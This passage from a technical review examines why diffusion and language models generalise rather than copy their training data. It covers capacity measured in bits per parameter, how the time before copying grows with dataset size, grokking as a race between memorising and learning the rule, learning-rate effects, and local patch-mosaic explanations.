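$$E_{\text{true}}\approx\frac{d\,s^{2}}{1+\psi s^{2}},\qquad E_{\text{copy}}\approx C\left(1-\frac{M}{N}\right)d\,s^{2},$$

where $\psi$ is the ratio of signal to noise and $C$ is a constant between 1 and 2. The first quantity does not depend on the size of the model. The second shrinks to zero as $M$ approaches $N$. They are equal at

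$$\frac{M}{N}=1-\frac{1}{C(1+\psi s^{2})}.$$

For example, with $C=1$ and $\psi s^2=4$, copying gives a lower training loss than representing the true distribution once the model has room for 80% of the training points, although a larger model can still represent that distribution.

Diffusion training averages over many noise levels, so the prediction also depends on how much weight each level receives. Buchanan and colleagues chose the weights that best fitted their trained models. The formula then located the switch to within one or two clusters, including in settings they had held out from the fit. The switch came when the model had about four fifths as many clusters as there were training points. The theory correctly predicted that the switching point would grow in proportion to the dataset, but the value of four fifths came from the fit. Synthetic images made by colouring clothing silhouettes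 gave a similar switch. It is unclear how far this applies to real networks, because each cluster in the model is already built to hold one example.

### Where diffusion models depart from the empirical score

Song, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* that larger networks come closer to the empirical score only for some inputs. The capacity view suggests that they should do so for all inputs.

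In many dimensions, Gaussian noise nearly always moves a training image by about the same distance, although it can in principle turn the image into any input. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 numbers and noise of standard deviation 1, that distance is about 55 and rarely below 53 or above 58. The noisy copies of each image therefore nearly all lie in a thin shell around it. At most noise levels the shells don't overlap, so the empirical score inside a shell points to the image at its centre. During generation, samples leave the shells after a few steps and enter regions where the network has had almost no training.

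Song and colleagues tested four sizes of an image transformer trained on ImageNet. Larger models matched the empirical score more closely inside the shells and departed from it more outside them. When the team added noise to training images and had the largest model remove it, the model recovered the originals over about 80% of the noise schedule. Any good denoiser would also recover an unseen photograph at low noise, so only the recoveries at high noise suggest memorisation.

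In a further experiment, Song and colleagues used one subset of ImageNet to define the empirical score. They then added noise to images from either that subset or a much larger one, and trained networks to match that score at the noisy images. Networks trained on inputs from the smaller subset generated new images, while those trained on inputs from the larger one copied. The target was the same in both cases, so a lack of room for a copying solution can't be the only reason that some networks generated new images. Ordinary training leaves a network free to depart from the empirical score between the shells. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet explain why this departure yields good images.

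### Counting stored bits in language models

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures the capacity of language models directly. It uses compression to separate text that a model has stored from text that it could predict anyway. If a model gives a text $x$ probability $p(x)$, arithmetic coding, a standard method, can encode the text in about $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits, so the code is shorter when the model predicts the text better.

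Their measure compares two models. A reference model $\theta$ stands for general knowledge of the kind of text in question, and $\hat\theta$ is the model under study. The unintended memorisation of $x$ is the number of bits that $\hat\theta$ saves when the reference is already available:

$$\mathrm{mem}_U(x)=-\log_2 p(x\mid\theta)+\log_2\max\{p(x\mid\hat\theta),\,p(x\mid\theta)\}.$$

If the reference model encodes a sentence in 100 bits and the trained model encodes it in 60, the trained model has memorised 40 bits of it. If the trained model takes 110 bits, it has memorised none of the sentence. What the trained model has learned about language in general does not count as memorisation, because the reference model has learned it too.

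With real text, the result depends on how good the reference is. Morris and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using random strings, drawing each token uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries 11 bits, and a string of 64 tokens carries 704. The strings have no grammar and no connection to each other, so no reference can predict them better than chance. If a model encodes a training string in 500 bits, it must have stored 204 bits about that particular string.

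They trained small GPT-style models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on larger and larger sets of these strings. The total number of bits stored rose with the size of the dataset, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. This figure is a lower bound on capacity, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the strings. Using 32-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision was not used for storage.

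At 3.6 bits each, 1.5 billion parameters would hold 5.4 billion bits, or 675 megabytes. This extrapolates well beyond the models whose capacity they measured, though they did check a related prediction at that size. They used the ratio of capacity to data to predict how well a simple test could tell a model's training texts from unseen ones, with a score of 0.5 meaning the test does no better than guessing. For 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on datasets of three sizes, they predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 and observed 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96.

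Morris and colleagues then trained models on short passages of web text with all duplicates removed. On small datasets, the models memorised as much as they could. As the amount of data approached the models' capacity, the models got worse at predicting unseen text, but once it exceeded that capacity, they improved rapidly, a pattern called double descent. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer store each passage separately has to share information between passages, and that this sharing produces generalisation. On the largest datasets, the models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones. Unintended memorisation also fell, partly because the measure compared each model with a stronger reference model and counted as zero whatever the reference predicted better.

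Current models are far past this point. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so at 3.6 bits per parameter it could store about 0.002 bits per token on average.

### Why estimates of capacity differ

| Study | What the network stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, all weights | Random token strings | 3.95 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random token strings | 3.5 to 3.8 |
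| Tan and colleagues, LoRA adapters | Random token strings | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Synthetic facts | about 2 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | 0.785 |

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li obtained the 2-bit figure in 2024 by training models on invented facts about invented subjects. They counted knowledge of facts, whereas Morris and colleagues counted any improvement in predicting a string, even one too small to change the model's most likely answer.

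The lowest figure comes from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026). Its networks learn one random label for each short input. The figure includes only the information in the label, about 7 bits per example, although the network must also store enough about the input to recognise it.

Even with the same data, measured capacity depends on how long a model is trained and which parameters are trained. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained all the weights of a 2.2-million-parameter model on random strings and found that it stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000. With about 37,000 trainable parameters, an adapter on the model's feed-forward layers stored 3.06 bits per parameter, while one on its attention layers stored 2.03. An adapter on a frozen network with random weights stored only 0.71, because that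 network could not make confident predictions. Adding a single trainable number to scale the network's outputs raised the figure to 3.23. Parameters therefore have no fixed capacity, and the figure of 3.6 bits describes a particular architecture after long training.

Parameter count still predicts how many facts a large model can recall. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 models with public weights, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on questions of increasing obscurity. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, which accounted for 91% of the variation. Newer models recalled no more than older ones of the same size, although small models have improved quickly at reasoning. Li argues that this is because skills can be compressed but arbitrary facts can't. For example, specifying which of 500 possible years an institution dates from takes about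 9 bits.

### Grokking as a race

Small networks that learn arithmetic provide a different test, because researchers can see exactly when a network stops relying on stored answers. Alethea Power and colleagues reported in 2022 that such a network can answer every training question correctly long before it can answer new ones, and then improve suddenly on the new ones. They named this grokking. (Morris and colleagues use the word for the improvement they saw when data exceeded capacity, but that was a comparison between training sets of different sizes, not a delay within one training run.)

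Song and Ye studied division modulo a prime number $p$, in which numbers wrap around after $p-1$. Modulo 7, for instance, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 2 times 5 is 10, which is 3 more than 7. They trained networks on half of the possible questions and tested them on the rest. A network can solve the task by storing the answers or by learning the rule, and later work has identified the rule-like computation that some grokking networks eventually learn.

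Networks with estimated capacities well above what the data required still learned the rule straight away, with no delay between training and test accuracy. If capacity determined when grokking occurs, it should begin as soon as a network is large enough to store the training answers. For $p=113$, the 6,328 training answers take about 6.85 bits each, or roughly 43,300 bits in total. At 0.785 bits per parameter, about 55,000 parameters should be enough to store them.

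Song and Ye explain this as a race. For each network size they measured how long the network took to learn random labels with the same information content, and how long it took to reach 99% accuracy on unseen divisions. In smaller networks, learning the rule was faster. Memorising sped up more steeply with size, so in larger networks it came first and the rule followed later, which is grokking. Memorisation time depended mainly on the fraction $f$ of the network's capacity that the data would fill:

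$$T_{\text{mem}}\approx 12\,e^{11.1f}.$$

This gives about 37 passes through the data when the labels would fill a tenth of the capacity, and about 3,100 when they would fill half. Capacity therefore affects the outcome well before a network is full, because it changes how quickly the network can memorise.

Across ten primes, the network size at which the two times were equal had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which grokking began, although grokking began at sizes about 32% smaller than predicted. The fitted curves also implied that no network of any size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. Song and Ye found consistent grokking at 173, 181 and 191, but not at 193, 197 or 199. The two times are hard to compare because a network may memorise while it learns the rule, and the size of the prediction error changed with the training settings. No one has yet measured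 the two times separately for natural text or images.

### Networks with room to spare

Counting bits explains a contrast that Gu and colleagues point out. An image classifier with fewer than 25 million parameters can learn random labels for nearly all of ImageNet's 1.28 million images, while a diffusion model with 56 million parameters did not memorise the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. A label chosen from 1,000 classes carries about 10 bits, so the classifier had to store roughly half a bit per parameter. To store the uncompressed CIFAR-10 images, the diffusion model would need to hold about 22 bits per parameter.

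But Gu and colleagues also showed that something other than lack of room stopped this diffusion model from copying. None of its samples were copies, even after 12,000 passes through the data. When they gave every training image its own meaningless label and retrained the model with the labels as an extra input, more than 65% of its samples were copies. The layer that processes the labels adds some parameters, but a smaller experiment makes it unlikely that these explain the change. With 5,000 images and only 1,000 random labels, copying rose from about 10% to over 90%. A label identifies which images to retrieve, which the network otherwise has to infer from the noisy input. One could reply that this inference also takes up room. In that case the relevant capacity depends on the task, and nobody can calculate it from the number of parameters and the size of the dataset.

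Total capacity is also a poor predictor of which texts a language model stores. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters could hold about 31 gigabytes, and a 300-page novel takes up less than one megabyte. Llama 3.1 70B memorised far more of *The Alchemist* than Qwen 2.5 72B did, although both had ample capacity for it.

Song and colleagues found that larger image transformers fitted their training data more closely and also produced better images. If models generalised only because they lacked room to memorise, adding parameters should make them generalise worse.

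In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) trained a diffusion model large enough to memorise its data. The model had about 500 million parameters and was trained on 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, or roughly ten parameters for every pixel value. At its best point in training, none of its samples were copies of training images, and it scored an FID of 5.4 (lower is better) against the full CIFAR-10 collection, most of which it had never seen. When trained on smaller subsets, the same network also improved on unseen images at first, but with further training every sample eventually became a copy.

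## The view that training ends before memorising begins

The oversized CIFAR-10 network that Favero and colleagues trained on 16,384 images made no copies at its best point in training, but by the end about 1% of its samples were copies. A network with room to store its whole dataset may therefore still generalise, because gradient descent finds the patterns that examples share well before it stores the examples. Whether the finished model copies then depends on when its developers stop training. This would explain why Majhi and Bagchi got more copies when they trained the same network on the same 1,000 images for three times as long.

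### When good samples and copies appear

Bonnaire and colleagues measured when both events happened. They shrank CelebA's celebrity faces to 32-by-32-pixel greyscale images and drew training sets of 128 to 32,768 faces. They trained a U-Net, a convolutional network that processes an image at several resolutions, with about 4 million parameters. Each training step used a random batch of up to 512 images. At 40 points during training, they generated 10,000 faces and scored them by FID against 10,000 unseen faces. They counted copies with the nearest-neighbour ratio test and its usual cut-off of 1/3.

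Sample quality levelled off after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies began to appear after roughly 300 steps per training image. These figures give the following times for three dataset sizes.

| Training images | Quality levels off (steps) | Copying begins (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 100,000 | 38,000 |
| 1,024 | 100,000 | 307,000 |
| 32,768 | 100,000 | 9.8 million |

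With 1,024 images, developers can train for up to three times as long as it takes to get good samples before copying begins, and with 32,768 they can train for almost a hundred times as long. At about 330 images, copying begins just as the samples become good. With fewer images, it begins before then, so no stopping point gives good new faces.

The samples from the 1,024-image model are consistent with this estimate. The share that were copies rose from zero after 190,000 steps to 47.2% after 1.62 million. The FID at the earlier point was 35.1, which is poor by modern standards, so "good" here means about as good as this network gets. The estimate for 32,768 images is less certain. Bonnaire and colleagues trained that model for 11 million steps, and its loss on unseen faces was still close to its loss on training faces. In the smaller datasets, the two losses separated some time before copies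 appeared. The largest dataset may therefore be close to the size at which this network can no longer memorise.

Across networks of 1, 4 and 16 million parameters, doubling the width halved both the time to good samples and the time to copying, so the ratio between them stayed the same. A developer who enlarges a network but keeps the same number of training steps may therefore get copies, but stopping as soon as quality levels off should prevent this.

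Bonnaire and colleagues also tested whether the pattern was specific to photographs or to U-Nets. They trained small networks of another kind on synthetic data from two Gaussian clusters, whose true distribution they knew. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's distribution and the true one fell almost to zero, stayed there, and rose when copying began. The training time at which copying began was again proportional to the number of training examples.

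### Why repetition does not explain the delay

The main experiments can't rule out the possibility that a network memorises an image once it has seen it often enough. Copying begins after 300 training steps for each image in the dataset, and each step uses 512 images. The network has therefore seen each image about 150,000 times when copying begins, for any dataset of at least 512 images. If so, a larger dataset would delay copying simply because each image comes up less often.

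Bonnaire and colleagues tested this by using the whole training set in every step, for datasets of 128 to 512 images. Every model therefore saw each of its images once per step, whatever the size of its dataset. The number of steps before copying began still grew in proportion to the size of the dataset, so a model trained on 512 images saw each image about four times as many times before it began copying as a model trained on 128. If repetition determined when copying began, it would have begun at the same step in every model.

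Favero and colleagues trained a small network with one hidden layer on 128 examples and varied the batch size from 8 to 128. The network fitted the empirical score after nearly the same number of updates at each batch size, although it saw each example 16 times as often with the largest batch as with the smallest. The timing of memorisation depends on the number of weight updates relative to the number of training examples.

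### Smooth parts first, sharp parts last

The explanation starts with the empirical score, which changes more abruptly between training points as the noise variance falls. With training points at −1 and +1, the score's slope at an input of zero is about −0.19 at noise variance 4 and 9,900 at variance 0.01. At the lower variance, the score goes from −80 at an input of −0.2 to +80 at +0.2. A large dataset produces one of these abrupt changes between each pair of neighbouring training points.

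Neural networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones, a pattern called spectral bias. According to Bonnaire and colleagues, the slowly varying part of the empirical score is close to the true score, while the rapidly varying part depends on which examples are in the training set. For a long time, a network therefore fits only the slowly varying part. It begins to copy training examples only after much more training, when it fits the rapidly varying part too.

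To calculate the two times, Bonnaire and colleagues used a random-features model, a two-layer network simple enough to solve exactly:

$$s_A(x)=\frac{A}{\sqrt p}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{Wx}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions in the data, $p$ is the number of hidden units and $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The first layer's weights $W$ are random and never change, so training adjusts only $A$. The training data are $n$ draws from a Gaussian distribution.

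Since the output is linear in $A$, the loss is quadratic, and the remaining error splits into $p$ independent directions. Along each direction, the error after training time $\tau$ has shrunk by the factor

$$e^{-2\Delta\lambda\tau/\psi_p},\qquad \psi_p=\frac{p}{d},$$

where $\Delta$ is the noise variance and $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of a matrix that records how the hidden units vary together on the noisy training data. Learning time is therefore proportional to $1/\lambda$. If one direction has an eigenvalue 100 times smaller than another, the network takes 100 times as long to learn it.

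For networks with many more hidden units than training examples, and many more examples than dimensions, the eigenvalues form three groups:

- About $d$ directions have large eigenvalues, which do not depend on $n$. Learning them reduces the loss on training data and unseen data alike.
- About $n$ directions, one for each training example, have small eigenvalues. Learning them reduces the training loss but increases the loss on unseen data.
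- The remaining $p-n-d$ directions affect neither loss.

The large eigenvalues are of order $p/d$, which cancels $\psi_p$ in the exponent, so the time to generalise is constant. The smallest eigenvalue in the memorising group is about $v^2p/n$, where $v^2$ depends on the noise level and on $\phi$. The time to memorise is then

$$\tau_{\text{mem}}\approx\frac{\psi_p}{\Delta\lambda_{\min}}\approx\frac{1}{\Delta v^{2}}\cdot\frac{n}{d},$$

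which is proportional to the number of training examples, as in the experiments with faces.

### Where the capacity view fits in

Bonnaire and colleagues combine these results with the capacity view in a diagram of dataset size against network size, which has three regimes. With few examples, the model memorises before its samples are good. With more examples, the network could still store them all, but its samples become good first, so training can stop before it memorises. Bonnaire and colleagues call this dynamical regularisation. Beyond a threshold that depends on the network, the dataset is too large to store however long training lasts. They call this architectural regularisation, and in the random-features model it begins when $n$ exceeds $p$.

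The longer a model trains, the more images it needs to avoid copying. Bonnaire and colleagues found that this number rose when they trained for three times as long as good samples required, and rose again at eight times. They expect it to settle at the capacity threshold if training never stopped, which would reconcile the two views. Gu and colleagues trained for ten times the usual number of passes when they measured how much a diffusion model can memorise, so their measurement is closer to capacity than one from an ordinary training run would be.

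### The same scaling in larger models and in text

Favero and colleagues independently found the same proportionality in a wider range of models. Their 500-million-parameter CIFAR-10 network began to copy at a time proportional to the size of its training set, for sets of 2,048 to 16,384 images. The same was true of Stable Diffusion 2.1, fine-tuned on up to 8,192 captioned images, and of a 165-million-parameter text model trained on 64 to 1,024 Wikipedia passages. The text model was a masked diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden characters, rather than an autoregressive one. Later experiments on CIFAR-10 confirmed the linear scaling.

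The number of steps per image before copying begins varies between set-ups, however. Favero and colleagues' largest CIFAR-10 run had already produced some copies when it ended after 16 steps per training image, whereas Bonnaire and colleagues' network needed about 300. Favero and colleagues' network was more than 100 times larger and used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. Bonnaire and colleagues found on their synthetic data that Adam greatly shortens both times. A developer would have to measure the number for each set-up, but small runs may be enough. Favero and colleagues used only runs with 2,048 images or fewer to predict when copying would begin with 16,384 images, and came within 12% of the measured time.

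They also repeated Kadkhodaie and colleagues' comparison of models with no training images in common, but followed the models throughout training. With only 2,048 faces in each set, the two models at first generated nearly identical images from the same noise. Once memorisation began, their outputs diverged, and each model's images became more like those in its own training set. Kadkhodaie and colleagues had needed far larger datasets to get such agreement from fully trained networks.

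Their theory applies to kernel regression, a simplified account of learning that describes very wide networks whose internal features hardly change. At a low noise level $\sigma$, the empirical score near a training image $x_i$ is almost exactly $(x_i-x)/\sigma^2$, a small patch in which every arrow points to that image. Favero and colleagues call such patches scorelets. To copy its training set, a model has to learn one around every image. Because each image accounts for only $1/n$ of the loss, its patch has only a weak effect on each update, and the time to learn it is at least of order

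$$\tau_{\text{mem}}\gtrsim\frac{n}{\sigma^{\nu}},$$

where $\nu$ depends on the kernel (1 for ordinary wide networks with ReLU units, 2 for random features). Small networks followed this scaling in both $n$ and $\sigma$, including networks whose features changed during training.

The same reasoning suggests why models copy duplicated images first. If an image occurs 100 times in the training set, its patch has 100 times the weight, so the model should learn it 100 times sooner. By Bonnaire and colleagues' figures, a model trained on 32,768 faces would begin copying that image after about 98,000 steps, just as its samples become good. Stopping early would then prevent copying of most images but not the most repeated ones, which matches the images researchers have extracted from Stable Diffusion.

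### What a model can learn before it copies

A long safe window is useful only if the model learns enough during it. Natural images don't allow an exact test of this, so Favero and colleagues trained diffusion models on strings from an artificial grammar, where they could check every output against the rules. The grammar starts with one hidden symbol and, in each of three rounds, replaces every symbol with a pair, producing a string of eight visible symbols. There are 16 symbols at each level and four possible pairs for each symbol, which allows about 262,000 different strings. The same group had earlier predicted that a network needs about 4,096 examples to learn all the rules.

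With 256 training examples, the model produced valid strings only once it had started to copy those examples. With 16,384, it produced mostly valid new strings long before it copied any examples. Partial generalisation occurs between these cases. In a deeper, five-level grammar, which needs roughly 10,000 examples, a model trained on 1,024 learned the rules governing neighbouring symbols but never those governing the whole string. Its errors at the deepest levels fell only when it began to copy.

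Two models trained on separate sets of 1,024 strings agreed closely until they began copying. Models can therefore agree because they have learned the same incomplete version of the rules. Favero and colleagues think the same kind of partial learning explains some of the incoherent faces generated by their models trained on 2,048 images.

### Learning rates too large to settle on copying

In the experiments so far, models eventually copy their training data if training continues for long enough. But Wu, Marion and colleagues (2025) argue in *Taking a Big Step* that a large enough learning rate, the factor that sets the size of each update, prevents a network from ever settling on the empirical score.

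Suppose the loss near its minimum is a valley with curvature $c$. With learning rate $\eta$, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1-\eta c$. If the curvature is 10 and the learning rate is 0.1, one step reaches the bottom. At a learning rate of 0.3, each step lands on the other side, twice as far from the bottom. Training can therefore settle only in valleys with curvature at most $2/\eta$.

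Wu and colleagues show that at low noise the empirical score bends so abruptly that any network close to it sits in a very narrow valley of the loss. They prove, for one-dimensional data and two-layer networks, that when the noise is low enough, no stable minimum can be arbitrarily close to the empirical score if the learning rate exceeds a threshold proportional to $\sigma^2$. The result also holds for gradient descent without random batches, so the cause is the size of the steps rather than their randomness.

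In a two-dimensional experiment, Wu and colleagues trained networks on ten points drawn from a Gaussian distribution. A learning rate of 0.05 gave samples close to the training points, while a learning rate of 2 gave samples spread out like the original Gaussian. They trained for proportionally longer at the lower rate, so the networks had comparable chances to converge. But the large rate also pushed the learned score towards a straight line, which can generate only a Gaussian. That suited these data but would be a very poor fit for photographs. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't guarantee better samples.

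The learning rate also can't explain why copying depends on dataset size. Bonnaire and colleagues used the same rate for all their face models, and it was evidently too low to prevent copying on the smaller datasets. The idea that copying requires precisely adjusted weights does have some independent support. Gegenfurtner, Jacobsen and colleagues found in *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) that small random changes to a trained model's weights, chosen to keep its loss low, reduce copying without ruining its samples.

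### Learning the surface before the points

If realistic images lie on a curved surface, as Ross and colleagues' framework assumes, a model could produce plausible new images by learning where that surface is. Two theoretical studies indicate that finding the surface is much easier than learning how the data are distributed along it.

Near the surface and at low noise, the log-density of the noisy data is approximately

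$$\log p_\sigma(x)\approx-\frac{r(x)^2}{2\sigma^{2}}+\log p(\pi(x))+\text{constant},$$

where $r(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to the surface, $\pi(x)$ is the nearest point on it and $p$ is the density of the data along the surface. The score is the gradient of this expression. The first term pulls a sample towards the surface with strength $r/\sigma^2$. For a sample 0.1 away, that is 10 at $\sigma=0.1$ and 1,000 at $\sigma=0.01$. The second term, which moves samples along the surface towards more common images, does not grow. A network can therefore make errors large enough to swamp the second term and still bring its samples to the surface. *When Scores Learn Geometry* (2025) derives separate error rates for the two tasks and finds that they differ sharply at low noise.

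*Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) connects this to the amount of data, and proves that a model with only a coarse score can generate new samples near the surface, with a density comparable to the true one. According to the survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), the error in this easier task falls almost as fast as $n^{-1/2}$, while the error in estimating the full distribution on a $k$-dimensional surface falls only as $n^{-1/k}$. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as much data in the easier task, but about a million times as much for the full distribution on a 20-dimensional surface.

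The proof assumes that the model has already learned the score accurately at moderate and high noise, so the evidence for the order of events in training comes largely from experiments. In those experiments, the learned score aligned with the direction to the surface early in training, and the model started copying later. "Comparable" is also a weak guarantee, because a model could generate some kinds of face several times too often and still satisfy it.

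### A rival explanation from noisy targets

*Generalization through variance* (Vastola, 2025) proposes a different cause. In the two-point example, training never gives the network the best output, only targets of +1 or −1 whose average is that output.

Vastola argues that this randomness helps models generalise. The targets vary most in regions between training examples, so a network's estimates are least reliable there. In Vastola's mathematical model, the average effect is like adding extra randomness during generation, mostly in those regions, and this fills the gaps between examples. The effect appears even in a toy sampler that uses the noisy targets directly, without a network. Vastola says learning dynamics almost certainly matter too, but mostly leaves them out.

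Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues (2025), in *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching*, tested this idea and found strong evidence against it. In flow matching, the input at time $t$ is $(1-t)$ times the noise plus $t$ times the image, so $t$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a clean image). Intuitions from two-dimensional data do not carry over to images. In two dimensions, the targets for a given input disagree through much of this range. For CIFAR-10, one training image has nearly all the weight before $t=0.2$, when the noise is still multiplied by 0.8 and the image by only 0.2, and from then on the target is hardly random.

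The next experiment made the targets less random by replacing the single training image with a weighted average of 128, 256 or 1,000 images, always including the one that the noisy input came from. This leaves the ideal solution unchanged. Models trained this way did slightly better on unseen images for both CIFAR-10 and CelebA, and averaging more images gave more consistent gains. If noisy targets caused generalisation, these models should have done worse.

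The test does not rule out a small contribution from target noise, because averages over 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are still somewhat random near the start of generation, the only stage where that noise is substantial. Bertrand and colleagues also judged these models by FID, although they show that a model trained on 1,000 images can have a low FID on unseen images while copying its training data. Still, the results go in the opposite direction from what the hypothesis predicts.

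### What the timing argument leaves open

Another experiment by Bertrand and colleagues raises a difficulty for the explanation of why copying comes late. They generated images by following the exact empirical solution up to some time $t$ and then switching to a trained network. Switching at $t = 0.2$ or earlier produced images as new as the network's own, while switching at $t = 0.4$ or later produced images almost the same as the exact solution's copies. Whether an image is new or a copy is therefore determined early in generation, while there is still more noise than image.

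Favero and colleagues' theory concerns low noise, and Bonnaire and colleagues measured overfitting at a single noise level, with a standard deviation of about 0.14. A sample's overall content is already fixed by the time it reaches that level, so the slow learning of sharp patches at low noise may explain only part of the delay before copies appear, or none of it. This does not affect the measured times, because both teams counted copies in finished samples.

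The evidence is also limited in scale. Bonnaire and colleagues used small grey images and at most 16 million parameters. Favero and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on a few thousand images but did not train a model of that kind from scratch. Neither team tested autoregressive language models. The theory uses an even simpler setting. For Gaussian data, the true score is the input multiplied by a negative constant, so a random-features network "generalises" once it has learned to shrink its input by the right amount. *Asymptotic Learning Curves for Diffusion Models with Random Features Score* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to data on a curved surface.

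A complete theory of the two times would still not explain why samples generated between them look like faces rather than blurs. Spectral bias explains why a network learns a smooth function first, but not why that function puts eyes and mouths in sensible places. The network's architecture probably matters, since models that assemble images from small local patches match real networks most closely early in training.

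## The view that architecture and image statistics prevent copying

The ideal denoiser copies because it compares the whole noisy image with every training image, and the whole image is usually enough to identify its source. The capacity and timing explanations cover why a network might not learn this comparison, but little of what it learns instead. On a third view, an image network computes each pixel mainly from nearby pixels, or from others that tend to vary with it. Those pixels often contain too little information to identify one training image, so the output combines material from many.

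### Waves that follow an image's contours

Kadkhodaie and colleagues offered an early explanation of this kind for the agreement between their models trained on separate sets of faces. They studied the denoiser's Jacobian, a table of how much each output pixel changes when each input pixel changes slightly. Its eigenvectors $e_k$ are patterns of light and dark, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ gives the fraction of a pattern that the denoiser keeps. Their networks add no constants at any layer, so the output for a noisy image $x$ is

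$$D(x)=\sum_k \lambda_k(x)\,\langle x,e_k(x)\rangle\,e_k(x),$$

where $\langle x,e_k\rangle$ measures how strongly the pattern is present in $x$. A good denoiser keeps the patterns in which the picture outweighs the noise. If the clean image contains a fixed pattern with strength $c$, the best fraction to keep is $c^2/(c^2+\sigma^2)$. With noise of 0.1, that is 90% for a strength of 0.3 and 8% for a strength of 0.03.

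The patterns, which Kadkhodaie and colleagues call a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis, change with the input. In a network trained on 100,000 faces, they were waves along the contours of the face and across its smooth regions. Such waves suit photographs in general, so a network that uses them doesn't need to retrieve a particular training image.

A network could learn these waves only because they are the best patterns for photographs, not because it has a built-in preference for them. To test for such a preference, Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained networks on artificial images for which they already knew the best patterns. For images made of smooth regions with smooth boundaries, such waves are close to optimal in theory, and the networks' error fell at nearly the best possible rate as the noise decreased.

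A second dataset contained images of single disks, which varied in only five ways: two coordinates, size, and the brightness of the disk and background. At low noise, the best denoiser keeps five patterns and removes everything else. Besides those five, the network kept waves along the disk's edge and across the background, which let extra noise through. The data did not require these waves, so they are good evidence of a built-in preference. Networks also did much worse on faces after the researchers rearranged the pixels of every face in the same way, which destroys contours and smooth regions.

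Kadkhodaie and colleagues don't define this class of patterns mathematically, and their account does not predict which image a model will generate. Transformers are a bigger problem for it, because they can generalise without these waves. In *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers*, An, Wang and colleagues (2024) found the same waves in a standard U-Net trained on 100,000 images, but none in a diffusion transformer. Yet with 1,000 or 10,000 training images, the transformer had a smaller gap between its errors on training and unseen images than a U-Net that used the same amount of computation.

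### Matching patches instead of whole images

Kamb and Ganguli started from two properties of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Locality means that each output pixel depends only on a patch of the input around it. Translational equivariance means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. Kamb and Ganguli then asked what the best possible denoiser would be under one or both of these constraints.

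The derivation resembles the one for the ideal denoiser $D^*$, but treats each pixel separately. Let $\Omega_q$ be the patch around pixel $q$. Under locality, the output at $q$ has to be the same for any two noisy images that match within $\Omega_q$. The value with the lowest squared error is then the average of the training images' values at $q$, weighted by how likely each image is to have produced the noisy patch:

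$$D_q(x;\sigma)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i^{q}\,y_{i,q},\qquad w_i^{q}=\frac{\exp\!\left(-\lVert x_{\Omega_q}-y_{i,\Omega_q}\rVert^{2}/2\sigma^{2}\right)}{\sum_j\exp\!\left(-\lVert x_{\Omega_q}-y_{j,\Omega_q}\rVert^{2}/2\sigma^{2}\right)}.$$

The only change from $D^*$ is that the distances cover a patch instead of the whole image, so each pixel has its own set of weights. An equivariant denoiser treats all positions alike, so it has to compare each patch with training patches from every position. For CIFAR-10, that means about 51 million patches instead of 50,000.

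| Constraint | What the formula compares | What it can generate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Whole images | Training images |
| Equivariance | Whole images in every shifted position | Shifted training images |
| Locality | Patches in the same position | Mosaics of patches in their original positions |
| Both | Patches from any position | Mosaics of patches in any position |

The feedback loop that makes the ideal denoiser copy also operates in the local models, but it acts separately in each part of the picture, so distant parts can settle on different training images. Kamb and Ganguli prove that each pixel in a finished sample equals the central pixel of the training patch closest to the patch around it. They call such a sample a locally consistent patch mosaic.

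Their simplest example has a training set of one black image and one white image. The ideal denoiser generates only those two images. In a finished sample from the local models, which use patches of 3 by 3 pixels, each pixel must have the majority colour of the patch around it. A lone black pixel on white breaks this rule, but horizontal stripes at least two pixels thick satisfy it. An image 32 pixels high can be divided into 16 two-pixel bands, and colouring each band black or white gives $2^{16}$, or 65,536, different pictures. The number of possible mosaics therefore grows exponentially with the size of the image, even with two training examples.

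### Predicting individual images

The theory is unusually easy to test because it gives a formula for the output, which can be compared with a trained network's output from the same starting noise. Kamb and Ganguli measured the patch size for each noise level in the trained networks and fitted nothing else. Patches were large at the start of generation and shrank to less than about five pixels across near the end.

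They compared each predicted image with the network's image pixel by pixel using $r^2$, the share of the variation in the network's image that the prediction accounts for. The median was between 0.94 and 0.96 for the best-matched network on each of four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 and CelebA. The medians ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 across both kinds of convolutional network they trained. The ideal denoiser's predictions were much less accurate.

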